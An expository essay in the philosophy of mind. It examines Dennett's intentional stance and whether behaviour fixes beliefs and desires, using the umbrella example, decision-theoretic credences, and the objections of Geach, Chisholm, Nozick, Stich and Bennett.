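# Dennett's intentional stance and whether behaviour fixes beliefs and desires

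## How one action can fit many beliefs and desires

To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named this strategy in 1971 and later held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively. His account relies heavily on behaviour, and a long-standing worry is that behaviour cannot determine what someone believes and wants, because quite different states of mind can lead people to do the same thing.

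If a man picks up an umbrella on his way out of the house, the natural explanation is that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A belief ought to fit the world, so his belief was false if the day stays fine. The world ought to fit a desire, so if he gets soaked, his desire to stay dry was unsatisfied rather than false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual name for this contrast, "direction of fit". Explaining his action requires both the belief and the desire. McGinn points out in *Belief, Desire, and Action* that someone who knows umbrellas keep the rain off may leave his at home because he wants to get soaked.

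A belief-desire pair is a belief and a desire that together would make an action reasonable. Many pairs besides the ordinary one would also make the man's action reasonable, and for each of them, he might do something else that would count in its favour.

| He believes | He wants | What would separate him from the ordinary man |
|---|---|---|
| The day will be hot and cloudless | Shade | He opens the umbrella in sunshine and leaves it behind under dark clouds |
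| The day will be dry | To look respectable | He carries it to the office whatever the forecast, and never on a country walk |
| The umbrella belongs to a colleague he will see today | To give it back | He comes home without it and takes no other |
| It will rain, and umbrellas draw the water onto whoever holds them | To get soaked | With no umbrella to hand, he lingers in a shower when others run for a doorway |

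These tests work only if we hold the rest of his psychology fixed. Opening an umbrella in sunshine suggests that he wants shade, unless he thinks a cloudburst is seconds away. A man who wants to get soaked might still run for the doorway if he thinks doorways are wetter than streets. We can keep defending a rival explanation this way for some time, but only by attributing increasingly strange beliefs to him.

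The umbrella is a stock example of the problem Dennett's view faces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show how hard it is to say what someone who believes it is raining is disposed to do. The believer will carry an umbrella only if he has one, remembers where it is, thinks it will help and would rather not get wet. Dennett did not build his view on this example, which does not appear in "True Believers", his best-known statement of the position. When he introduced the stance in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), his examples were a chess-playing computer and a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

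McGinn doubts that every action has a belief-desire pair behind it. A person who flexes a finger wants to flex it and does so without any belief about the best means. If he is right, the belief-desire model fits only some actions. But it fits best when someone uses a tool for a purpose, so his doubt doesn't affect the umbrella example.

### Intentionality

Beliefs and desires are about things, and philosophers call this intentionality. The word has no special connection with doing things on purpose, and in 1971 Dennett capitalised it to keep the two senses apart. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm turned the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's idea of intentionality into tests on sentences.

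One of Chisholm's tests is whether the object has to exist. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are none, but he cannot sit in a tub unless there is a tub. Another is whether a sentence implies that the clause within it is true or false. Neither "James believes there are tigers in India" nor its denial implies that there are tigers there or that there are none. The third is whether one description of a thing can be replaced by another. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Although Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, it does not follow that they knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

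Sentences about the umbrella man divide in the same way. "He is holding an umbrella" implies that there is an umbrella, but "he expects rain" does not imply that it will rain. He can also think of the same object under different descriptions, so even more sets of beliefs and desires fit his behaviour. If the umbrella is his neighbour's, then he has taken his neighbour's umbrella, but taking it does not show that he thinks of it as his neighbour's. An observer who has correctly identified every object the man deals with still has to find out how he thinks of them.

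### The choice in numbers

Beliefs and desires also come in strengths, and decision theory puts numbers on them. In the terms of the course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certain that not) and 1 (certain), and a utility is a number for how strongly a person wants or dislikes an outcome. Utility covers everything the person cares about, selfish or otherwise. Suppose the umbrella man has these:

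| | Rain (credence 0.8) | Dry (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −2 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

Getting caught in the rain is bad, and carrying an umbrella about on a dry day is a small nuisance. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the credence in the state that would produce it:

- taking it: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4
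- leaving it: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

The standard assumption is that a rational agent picks the act with the greatest expected utility, so he takes the umbrella.

We can also reason in the other direction, from his act to his credence. If *p* is his credence in rain and the utilities stay the same, taking the umbrella is worth −2(1 − *p*) and leaving it is worth −10*p*, so taking it is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/6. An observer who saw him take it, and somehow knew all four utilities, could conclude only that his credence in rain was at least one in six, which is far too weak to show that he believes it will rain.

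An observer who does not know the utilities can conclude even less. Imagine a man who gives rain a credence of only 0.1 but dreads getting wet, so that being caught without an umbrella is worth −50 to him. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1.8 and leaving it −5, so he takes it even though he is fairly confident the day will be dry. He differs from the ordinary man mainly in how much he minds getting wet, yet the usual explanation of his action gets his belief wrong. The course text gives a similar example of a forager who is 0.8 confident that a mushroom is edible. A good meal is worth +1, death −100 and going hungry −1, so eating the mushroom has an expected utility of −19.2 and abstaining −1. Anyone who concluded from her leaving the mushroom that she thought it was poisonous would be mistaken.

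The lover of shade can match the original figures exactly. Give him a credence of 0.8 in a dry, sunny day. Let being out in the sun without an umbrella be worth −10, and let him rather enjoy rain on his face, so that carrying an umbrella in the rain is worth −2 and doing without one there is worth 0. Taking the umbrella comes to −0.4 and leaving it to −8, just as before. The two men agree about which act is better and even about the size of the gap, while disagreeing about the weather and about what is unpleasant in it. (Multiplying all of one man's utilities by ten would also leave his choice alone, but that is a change of scale and not a new state of mind.)

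A bet would tell them apart. Each man would choose whether to receive a small prize if it rains or if it stays dry. The ordinary man should choose rain, and the lover of shade should choose dry weather. This test also relies on an assumption about desire, namely that each man values the prize equally in wet and dry weather.

### What "behaviour" covers

So far the evidence has been a single act. "Behaviour" can also mean everything a person does in a lifetime, or everything the person is disposed to do. A disposition here is what someone would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A man who spends his life in a rainy town may never have an umbrella in his hand on a cloudless day. Nothing he does in his life then shows whether he would have opened it, but what he would have done is still one of his dispositions.

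The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a president's flatterer who is disposed to act as if she thought him good and wise, though she believes the opposite. It offers her as someone who has the right dispositions but lacks the belief. One compliment shows very little about what she believes, and if the president stays in power until she dies, she may flatter him all her life. But if she would not have voted for him in a secret ballot or defended him after his fall, she never had an admirer's dispositions, although nothing she did revealed this. The encyclopedia's description of her therefore seems too quick, unless her flattery would have survived every such change of circumstances.

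On this approach, having a belief must involve more than one disposition. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett compares this to having a bank balance. Having a balance of a certain size means that the bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain amount, charge interest at a certain rate, release notes from its machines, and so on through a large set of interlocking conditionals. The bank need not keep a box of cash with the customer's name on it. Dennett admits that the comparison is too favourable to the theory of mind, since a bank can spell out its dispositions definitively and nobody can do that for vanity or wit.

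The idea of "all dispositions" has two complications. First, what someone is disposed to do can differ from what he would in fact do. Markus Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, gives the standard example of a glass that is fragile but would not break if struck, because a sorcerer would instantly protect it. Second, a person may have beliefs and hardly any way to act on them. The usual example is a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. A milder example is Rodin's *Thinker*, which critics pressed on the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle for the rest of his life. The figure's frown and posture fit many accounts of what he is thinking. Some philosophers respond by including dispositions to think and feel as well as dispositions to act. This makes the theory more plausible, but it partly gives up the claim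 that behaviour settles what a person believes and desires.

The umbrella example may involve underdetermination or indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines an attribution when it fits several and does not show which is correct. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on the morning he died, but nothing we could now find out would tell us which. An attribution is indeterminate when there is no fact about which of several is correct. Whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald may be indeterminate, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has.

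Everyone can agree that one act is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and desires. Considering the rest of the person's life rules out some of these combinations, and considering his dispositions rules out more. But two attributions might fit all his dispositions equally well. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour can then say that one attribution is correct, even though behaviour doesn't reveal which. Someone who thinks belief is nothing more than dispositions has to accept that it is indeterminate which is correct. The umbrella example alone is therefore no objection to Dennett, who never claimed that one act fixes a belief. An objection needs competing attributions that fit all of a person's dispositions equally well.

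### The circularity objection

There is a different difficulty with defining belief in terms of behaviour. Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering-can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Peter Geach replied in *Mental Acts* (1957; passage reproduced in Place 1999, *Ryle's Behaviorism*) that Ryle had assumed a desire without saying so. A gardener would do these things if he wanted the garden to flourish, he argued, but a corrupt or discontented servant who wanted it ruined might expect the same rain and do none of them.

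Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Geach suggests that Johnson may have begun by standing about bareheaded until the threatened shower fell. If so, he stood in the open without a hat because he expected rain, and no onlooker could have recognised that expectation in his behaviour without knowing that he wished to do penance. The umbrella case shows that many beliefs could lie behind one act, while Johnson's case shows that the same belief can lead one man to reach for an umbrella and another to bare his head.

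One might define believing that it will rain as being disposed to take an umbrella. Johnson is a counterexample, so the definition needs the condition "if one wants to stay dry". But wanting to stay dry is presumably being disposed to take an umbrella if one believes it will rain, so each definition uses the word that the other was meant to explain.

Chisholm reached the same result, also in 1957, by trying to define expectation without words such as "believes" or "wants". He chose expectation as the most promising case. On the proposal he examined, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt, with "fulfil" and "disrupt" defined in terms of reinforcement and surprise. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes, he might meet her but take her for someone else, so that nothing is fulfilled, or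 meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. The definition therefore has to mention who he takes her to be. He might also meet his aunt at the station while believing it to be the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so the definition has to mention where he believes he is. He might not care about his aunt, or might want something else more. Each correction brings back the kind of word the definition was meant to avoid.

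A footnote in the same chapter discusses a definition of belief, suggested by R. B. Braithwaite, that is closer to the umbrella example. On this definition, a man believes something if, given his motives, he will act in a way that tends to satisfy him if the thing is true and not if it is false. Chisholm's counterexample was the people who went over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing that the water at the bottom was deep. Their action did not tend to satisfy that wish, even though the belief was true. Even if the definition could be adjusted to handle this case, it would still need an account of wishing that did not mention belief.

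Asking people what they believe doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also an act. As Schlosser notes, a person may not want to say what he believes or may be afraid to. We also need to know what his words mean. Chisholm considered a proposal by Rudolf Carnap on which the meaning of *Hund* for Karl, a German speaker, depends on which things he would apply the word to. If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes to "*Hund?*", the proposal implies that the fox satisfies his word for dog. The obvious revision is to say that the word applies to whatever Karl must *believe* a thing to be before he will use it, but this explains meaning in terms of belief. Carnap later conceded that an account of what words designate should rest on belief.

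Schlosser argues that the link with desire is part of what a belief is, so any adequate account would have to include it, and the difficulty is therefore more than a list of exceptions. This difficulty counts heavily against the programme of translating talk about the mind into talk about behaviour alone, and the philosophers who sketched that programme gave it up. It does not count against describing each attitude by its dispositions while also mentioning other attitudes, and it does not rule out defining all the mental terms together, as functionalists later did. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectancies in infants and animals might be definable without intentional terms, and claimed only that Brentano's thesis had some justification until someone carried out the wider programme.

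Place defended Ryle with an analogy from physics. Voltage and resistance are both respectable dispositional properties, though nobody can predict the current in a wire without knowing both. The analogy does show that two dispositions can depend on each other for their effects without either being suspect. But a current of 2 amperes fits 10 volts across 5 ohms and equally 20 volts across 10 ohms, much as the umbrella fits both the ordinary man and the lover of shade. An electrician can find out which it is by putting in a component of known resistance. It is much less clear whether an interpreter can do the same for belief and desire, by taking some desire as known before knowing any of the beliefs. Dennett accepted the dependence from the start, writing in 1971 that "the circularity of these interlocking specifications is no accident". He looked for starting points in what a creature needs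 to survive, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that evolution has designed it well.

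## Dennett's predictive strategy and his test for having beliefs

In 1971, Dennett set out three ways of predicting what a thing will do, one of which is the intentional stance. His main example was a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to know its next move. In principle, the opponent could take the physical stance, which means finding out the physical state of every part of the machine and using the laws of physics to trace the effects of each keystroke through to the printed reply. But the machine has far too many parts for anyone to do this. We usually keep the physical stance for simpler predictions, such as that a branch will break when the snow comes, and for breakdowns. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that an unplugged computer will make no move.

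From the design stance, we ignore what a thing is made of and assume that it will work as designed. Someone who had the computer's program could work out its reply by carrying out the instructions by hand. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. We can tell from a glance at the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. The prediction fails if the clock is faulty, and we can't use the design stance to predict what the clock will do if somebody fills it with liquid helium, so we have to go back to physics for that. We can also take the design stance towards hearts and kidneys, though no engineer designed them.

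By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still predict a computer's move from the intentional stance, by working out the best move given the aims of chess, the rules, and the information the computer had about the position. These predictions are riskier, because a computer in perfect working order may still play badly, and the opponent may not be good enough to find the best move. They also depend on what information he thinks the computer has. If he thinks it has information about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, he should expect it to play differently.

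A person can take the intentional stance towards a computer to play against it, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to go on asking whether the computer really had beliefs, because his definition of an intentional system required only that we could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

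### The rules for attributing beliefs and desires

When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent and attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Most of the detail in *True Believers* is about what "ought to have" means.

People generally come to know about the things around them. If a man watched someone load a gun, we would need an extraordinary story to accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But people don't take in everything in front of them. Dennett could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, but he normally doesn't know it because he doesn't care. His rule is therefore to attribute to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He admits that this attributes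 slightly too much, since people forget even important things. The rule also leaves out false beliefs.

We have to explain how a person came to hold a false belief, and the explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. Someone may believe a falsehood because he believes, perhaps correctly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. A man who hallucinates a snake on a barstool is still right that he is sitting in a bar, that there is a stool a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. A stranger in a bar once telephoned a biologist colleague of Dennett's to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett thinks we could perhaps accept that the stranger really believed rabbits were birds, but only if we heard a bit more about him.

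It follows that most of anyone's beliefs are true. Dennett guesses that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside his rule, though he doubts there is any agreed way to count them. An obvious counterexample seems to be a thinker like Democritus, whose whole physics we can suppose was false. Dennett replies that Democritus also had a vast number of ordinary beliefs, about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, and that these would have survived if he had forgotten his physics.

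The rule for desires begins with things that people want without needing a further reason: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. We then add whatever the person believes is good for him or is the best means to something else he wants. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does. Speech lets us attribute much more specific desires, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It can also make desires look more specific than they were. If waiters asked how many baked beans we would like, we would have to name a number, although we had not wanted any particular number.

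Dennett starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downwards. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from his beliefs and never believes a contradiction. In practice, we only need to assume that an agent will see the consequences that matter to what he is doing at the moment.

### The umbrella under these rules

Suppose the man with the umbrella heard a forecast of rain at breakfast and can see dark clouds from the hall. He is about to walk to work, so the weather matters to him, and we attribute to him the belief that it will probably rain. Comfort is one of the basic desires, so he wants to stay dry. He knows what umbrellas are for and sees his in the stand. A rational man with these beliefs and desires would take the umbrella, so we predict that he will.

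We can make this prediction from his surroundings and needs, before he has done anything. An observer who starts from the action runs into the circularity already described. In Dennett's 1971 example, a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Dennett answers that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances, so over the long run their actions and assertions do show what they believe. He accepts that any single piece of evidence remains conditional.

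The rules make some rival explanations of the umbrella much less plausible than others. If a man takes it for shade under dark clouds, he must believe that the day will be hot and cloudless, and since he has seen the clouds, we have to explain why he believes this. Perhaps he read the forecast for another city and thinks they will clear. If he wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas draw water onto whoever holds them, we have to explain both the desire and the belief. On a blazing morning, though, we could easily explain the umbrella as shade, and would instead have to explain why he expected rain. He might also be returning the umbrella to a colleague. That is an ordinary thing to want, so the rules don't exclude it, and to find out whether he is doing that we would have to learn something about his past, such as whether he borrowed an umbrella last week.

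The same approach helps us work out the strengths of beliefs and desires. Suppose the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, so we attribute to him a credence of 0.1 in rain. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is again worth −2 to him and he takes it, being caught in the rain without it must be worse than −18, or he would have left it at home. We can infer this about his desires from his action because we had already settled his beliefs from his evidence. The inference depends on our assumption that he believes what his evidence supports.

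When one of these predictions fails, we usually revise the beliefs and desires we attributed before we doubt the person's rationality. If the man walks out into a downpour without his umbrella, we suppose he didn't look outside or was in too much of a hurry to care. We give up the intentional stance only when our predictions about someone keep failing, and then we may fall back on the design stance and learn how they respond to things by watching them.

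### The test for having beliefs

Dennett's test builds on the success of this procedure. A system that we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is an intentional system, and therefore a believer. To believe that *p*, for any proposition *p*, is to be an intentional system whose "best (most predictive) interpretation" includes *p* among its beliefs. The man therefore believes it will rain if that belief belongs to the set of beliefs and desires that best predicts his behaviour as a whole, whatever he happens to do with his umbrella this morning. (Two interpretations might predict him about equally well, and how much of a realist Dennett can be depends partly on what he says about such ties.)

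The predictions need not be exact. In a typical chess position there are many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so the stance narrows the options even when it doesn't identify a single move. Dennett asks what would happen if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Nobody could predict people's exact words, but we can be fairly sure that the president would confer with the cabinet and dismiss the secretary, that journalists would report it, and that readers would write letters about the editorials.

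The test also does not require anyone to adopt the stance. For Dennett, we are free to adopt it or not, but whether it would succeed if we did is an objective matter. In 1971 he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. One natural reading of this is that a thermostat could be a believer for a householder but not for an engineer who understands the mechanism. By 1981 Dennett accepted that he had invited this reading, and rejected it.

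Everything might pass Dennett's test. The lectern in his lecture room can be interpreted as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored its beliefs and desires to fit, so we gained no predictive power. If a porter moves the lectern into the corridor, it stays there too, and we have to say either that it now believes the corridor is the centre of the world or that it wants to go back but can't move. Neither interpretation yields a prediction that we couldn't have made from the lectern's weight.

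The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do. But Dennett saw that this might reflect our own limits. A being who knew enough physics could predict people without the stance, just as we can predict a lectern without it.

### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour from physics alone. They would see clouds of particles where we see brokers and buildings, and could predict days ahead the ink marks on the ticker tape reporting the closing Dow Jones average. If they would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, it seems that we are believers only from the point of view of creatures as limited as ourselves.

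Dennett replied that the Martians would miss what physically different events can have in common. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have moved his fingers differently or used different words, or another broker could have placed the order. Each of these events would still have been an order for 500 shares, with much the same effect on the market. Dennett compares recognising this to understanding an engine, which involves seeing that various devices could serve as its spark plugs.

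He then imagines a Martian and a human competing at prediction. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tell him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, yet can tell that the man who gets out to buy the wine will get back in, which looks like magic to the Martian.

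Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with a human must already be treating her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He suggests that she could learn the Martian's language and disguise herself as a Martian. When he gave the paper at Oxford, a member of the audience raised a harder objection. If the Martian's calculations cover the woman as well as the car, he will have predicted her prediction and will not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

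The Martians may not be missing any facts. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, and do the same for every other way of placing the order. But they have no reason to group these cases together. Still, the grouping isn't arbitrary, because the cases have similar effects whether or not anybody is interested in them. That is enough to answer the charge that our having beliefs depends on the observer's limitations.

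Another story about Martians is more awkward for Dennett. He once conceded that it would upset our ordinary views about believers to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stephen Stich asks why it should in a 1981 paper, reprinted as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011). The puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else, so by Dennett's test they would have beliefs. Dennett could answer that the Martian and the puppet together are the system that passes the test, since the puppet would collapse if the signal failed. This reply seems right, but it makes the test depend on where the control comes from, which the puppet's ordinary behaviour might never reveal.

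### From the thermostat to a believer

Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as an intentional system of the simplest kind. We might say that it can believe the room is too cold or too hot, can believe the boiler is on or off, and wants the room warmer. But the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, because nothing inside it is specific to heat. We would more accurately say that it can believe that some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K, where the letters could stand for almost anything.

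Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing a fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the draught-proofing. An interpretation has to make sense of each addition. With one sensor and one switch, "the tank is too empty" fits as well as "the room is too cold". Once the device responds to shivering people and the price of fuel, the reading about the tank no longer explains what it does. A system with enough such connections would work properly only in surroundings very like its own, and it would notice and change its state if we moved it to different ones. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and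 about this very room.

Dennett borrows an analogy with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short message in cipher may have several quite different solutions, but the longer the text, the smaller the chance that two unrelated solutions both work. Dennett thinks the chance of two radically different and equally good interpretations of a human being is negligible in practice, though it never disappears in principle. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone transported there in his sleep would never know. Dennett says our beliefs are about one thing and not its twin because of our actual connection to it, so a man who believes that the boiler is on has a belief about the boiler in his own cellar.

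Dennett's examples mainly concern what a belief is about, and it is less obvious that added complexity also settles how much of the behaviour to explain by belief and how much by desire. Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. It might want 20 degrees and be right about the temperature, or it might want 22 and always believe that the room is two degrees warmer than it is. Both readings predict the same switching, but the rule that we should attribute true beliefs favours the first. Adding more senses and more kinds of action also favours the first, because on the second reading the device must then make the same error about any temperature it hears people mention, and correct for it when working out how much fuel to buy. The second reading becomes a worse explanation as the device becomes more complicated, but it can still fit the device's behaviour.

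The test is more demanding than it looks, because anything that could pass it as thoroughly as a human being does would have to be extremely complicated inside. Dennett thinks some version of the language of thought hypothesis, on which the brain stores beliefs in something like sentences, is probably true, but his test doesn't depend on it.

### Stich on irrational believers

Stich's main objection is that rationality can't be part of what it is to have beliefs, because we constantly attribute beliefs to people who reason badly. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have miscalculated, or forgotten to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations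 make sense, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, who believes everything that follows from his beliefs.

Desires raise the same problem. Stich imagines a successful and healthy writer who wants to die, a man who eats a chocolate bar knowing it will give him a week of painful hives, and a collector who dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday looking for a spider in the Nevada desert. The collector isn't irrational, but it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want the spider, so if people have only the desires they ought to have, he doesn't want it. Stich adds that a branch of psychology studies mistakes in reasoning, and that its findings would be incoherent if believers could not make such mistakes.

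Dennett has given two replies that are hard to reconcile. In 1971 he argued that when someone contradicts himself, there is no coherent description of what he believes. We can take him at his word and attribute an irrational set of beliefs to him, or we can insist that he is rational and reject what he says, but neither option is stable. Dennett thought that building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. If a population of bad players made three illegal moves a game without noticing, they would still be playing chess, but incorrectly.

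The chess analogy supports less than Dennett wanted. It shows that a mistake is a mistake only by some standard, which Stich can accept. It doesn't show that mistakes are impossible to describe. We can say which illegal move a player made, and there is likewise nothing incoherent about a man who has added up his bank account wrongly.

Dennett also suggested that natural selection would have made most beliefs true and most reasoning sound. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid all similar-looking food, even if most of it is harmless. And a way of reasoning may usually give the right answer in an animal's normal surroundings without being valid. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever selection favours, but then we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what an animal ought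 to believe, and we would have to study its physiology and history before using the stance.

Dennett's other reply is much better. He allows that we correct the ideal using what we have learned about how people actually think, and insists only that these corrections are additions to a framework of rationality. For example, to explain the lemonade seller's short change as a slip in arithmetic, we have to assume that he knows what a quarter is worth, wants to give the right change and is trying to subtract. Adding the boy's weakness at sums to the interpretation also makes it do better on Dennett's own test, because it lets us predict that he will get the change wrong again tomorrow.

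Stich prefers this reply too, but says it still gives rationality too large a role. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing people with ourselves, so it becomes harder to say what someone believes when they make mistakes that we can't imagine making. In one of his examples, an engineer fails to draw a conclusion that nobody could have drawn until a mathematician proved a new theorem. In another, a worker has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when the red light flashes, sees it flash, and says that it never occurred to him to give the order. Both failed to act on something that followed from what they knew, but we believe the engineer at once and look for a hidden motive in the worker. Stich also doubts that anyone knows what beliefs a creature ought to have. For example, it is hard to say whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that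 there is food there.

These objections defeat the claim that believers must be ideally rational, but an interpreter must still assume some degree of rationality. If we could attribute any amount of irrationality, we could say that the umbrella man wants to get soaked, knows that umbrellas keep the rain off, and takes one anyway because he never acts on what he knows. That explanation would fit any other action just as well, so it would predict nothing. Both Dennett's ideal and Stich's comparison with ourselves exclude it by limiting how much irrationality we can attribute.

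### Bennett's unity condition

Another critic, Jonathan Bennett, agreed with most of what Dennett said about belief but thought Dennett had failed to justify it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett asks why we should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would go deeper and could be more precise. Hardly anyone now thinks chemistry leaves some of the movements unexplained. We might answer that we often don't know the chemistry, but this makes talk of belief a stopgap. Or we might say we need no justification, since we can look at animals however we like. Bennett complains that much of Dennett's writing sounds like this, and thinks this is why people get so angry about the thermostat.

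His own answer is that explanations in terms of belief and desire group together things that a chemical description would keep separate. An animal that hunts rabbits may run, dig, swim or keep still, and it may be responding to a sound, a smell or a movement in the grass. It is hard to believe that all these episodes share a chemical feature that is absent from everything else the animal does. But in all of them it does what it thinks will get it food. Seeing this lets us predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't say how.

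Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, turns this into a requirement, which he calls the unity condition. A system genuinely has beliefs and desires only if some class of its responses falls under a single explanation in terms of a goal and what the system thought would achieve it, but not under any single mechanistic generalisation. A mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of bodily movement. For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That generalisation fully explains the behaviour, so we have no reason to mention what the creature wants.

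The thermostat fails in the same way. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70, and a single mechanism accounts for both. Bennett holds that it is false, as well as unnecessary, to say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 68. He thinks we would react similarly if we found that one simple mechanism linked a fly's position to the movement of a chameleon's tongue. The condition comes in degrees, and he offers it as necessary for having beliefs, not as sufficient.

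Bennett has to allow for animals' mistakes. We can't say that a hungry animal snapping at a piece of bark was in a situation where it could get food, so he says that its situation was relevantly similar, given its senses, to ones where it could, and that it moved in a way that would probably have brought it food in those situations. Christopher Peacocke objected that on Bennett's view a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that this is the right result if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, but that it meets his condition if it makes that movement in response to many different clues.

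Dennett was not persuaded that any of this drew a sharp line. In his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993), he objected that where one theorist sees responses with a common goal, another will see separate reflexes and regard the goal as an inflated summary of them. In his view, nothing is an ideal intentional system, just as no bearing is free of friction, and real systems only approximate the ideal more or less well. He also rejected the charge that he left interpreters with too little guidance. He said that the assumption of rationality and the rule against attributing more thought than the behaviour requires were "not mild at all", and that Bennett's suggestions followed from them.

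Dennett and Bennett are close on the main point. Dennett's answer to Nozick was that beliefs and desires pick out what physically different events have in common, and Bennett's condition makes that a requirement. Bennett noted that a shared goal might be a coincidence. A man might hate about forty cities, each for its own reason, and they might be the only ones he knows that are divided into wards, but this gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards. Similarly, we can expect an animal to find new ways of getting food only if something such as evolution or learning explains why it already has so many. Dennett agreed, and said he could not see how this differed from his own view. They disagree about the thermostat. Bennett's position seems preferable here because he can explain why it is odd to call a thermostat a believer, while Dennett can only say that it is a very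 poor one.

Bennett also uses the condition to decide what an animal believes and wants. In the umbrella case, we look at all the occasions on which the man takes it and ask what they have in common. If they include mornings when he has heard a forecast, seen clouds or noticed a neighbour's wet coat, the common factor is evidence of rain. If they are the mornings when he goes to the office, whatever the weather, he probably wants to look respectable. The method is worse at distinguishing a strong belief with a mild desire from a weaker belief with a stronger desire. A man who always gives rain half the odds that the forecast warrants, but minds getting wet twice as much, will take his umbrella on exactly the same mornings as the ordinary man. To prefer the ordinary explanation, we need Dennett's rule that people believe what they ought to.

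## Instrumentalism and mild realism about tied interpretations

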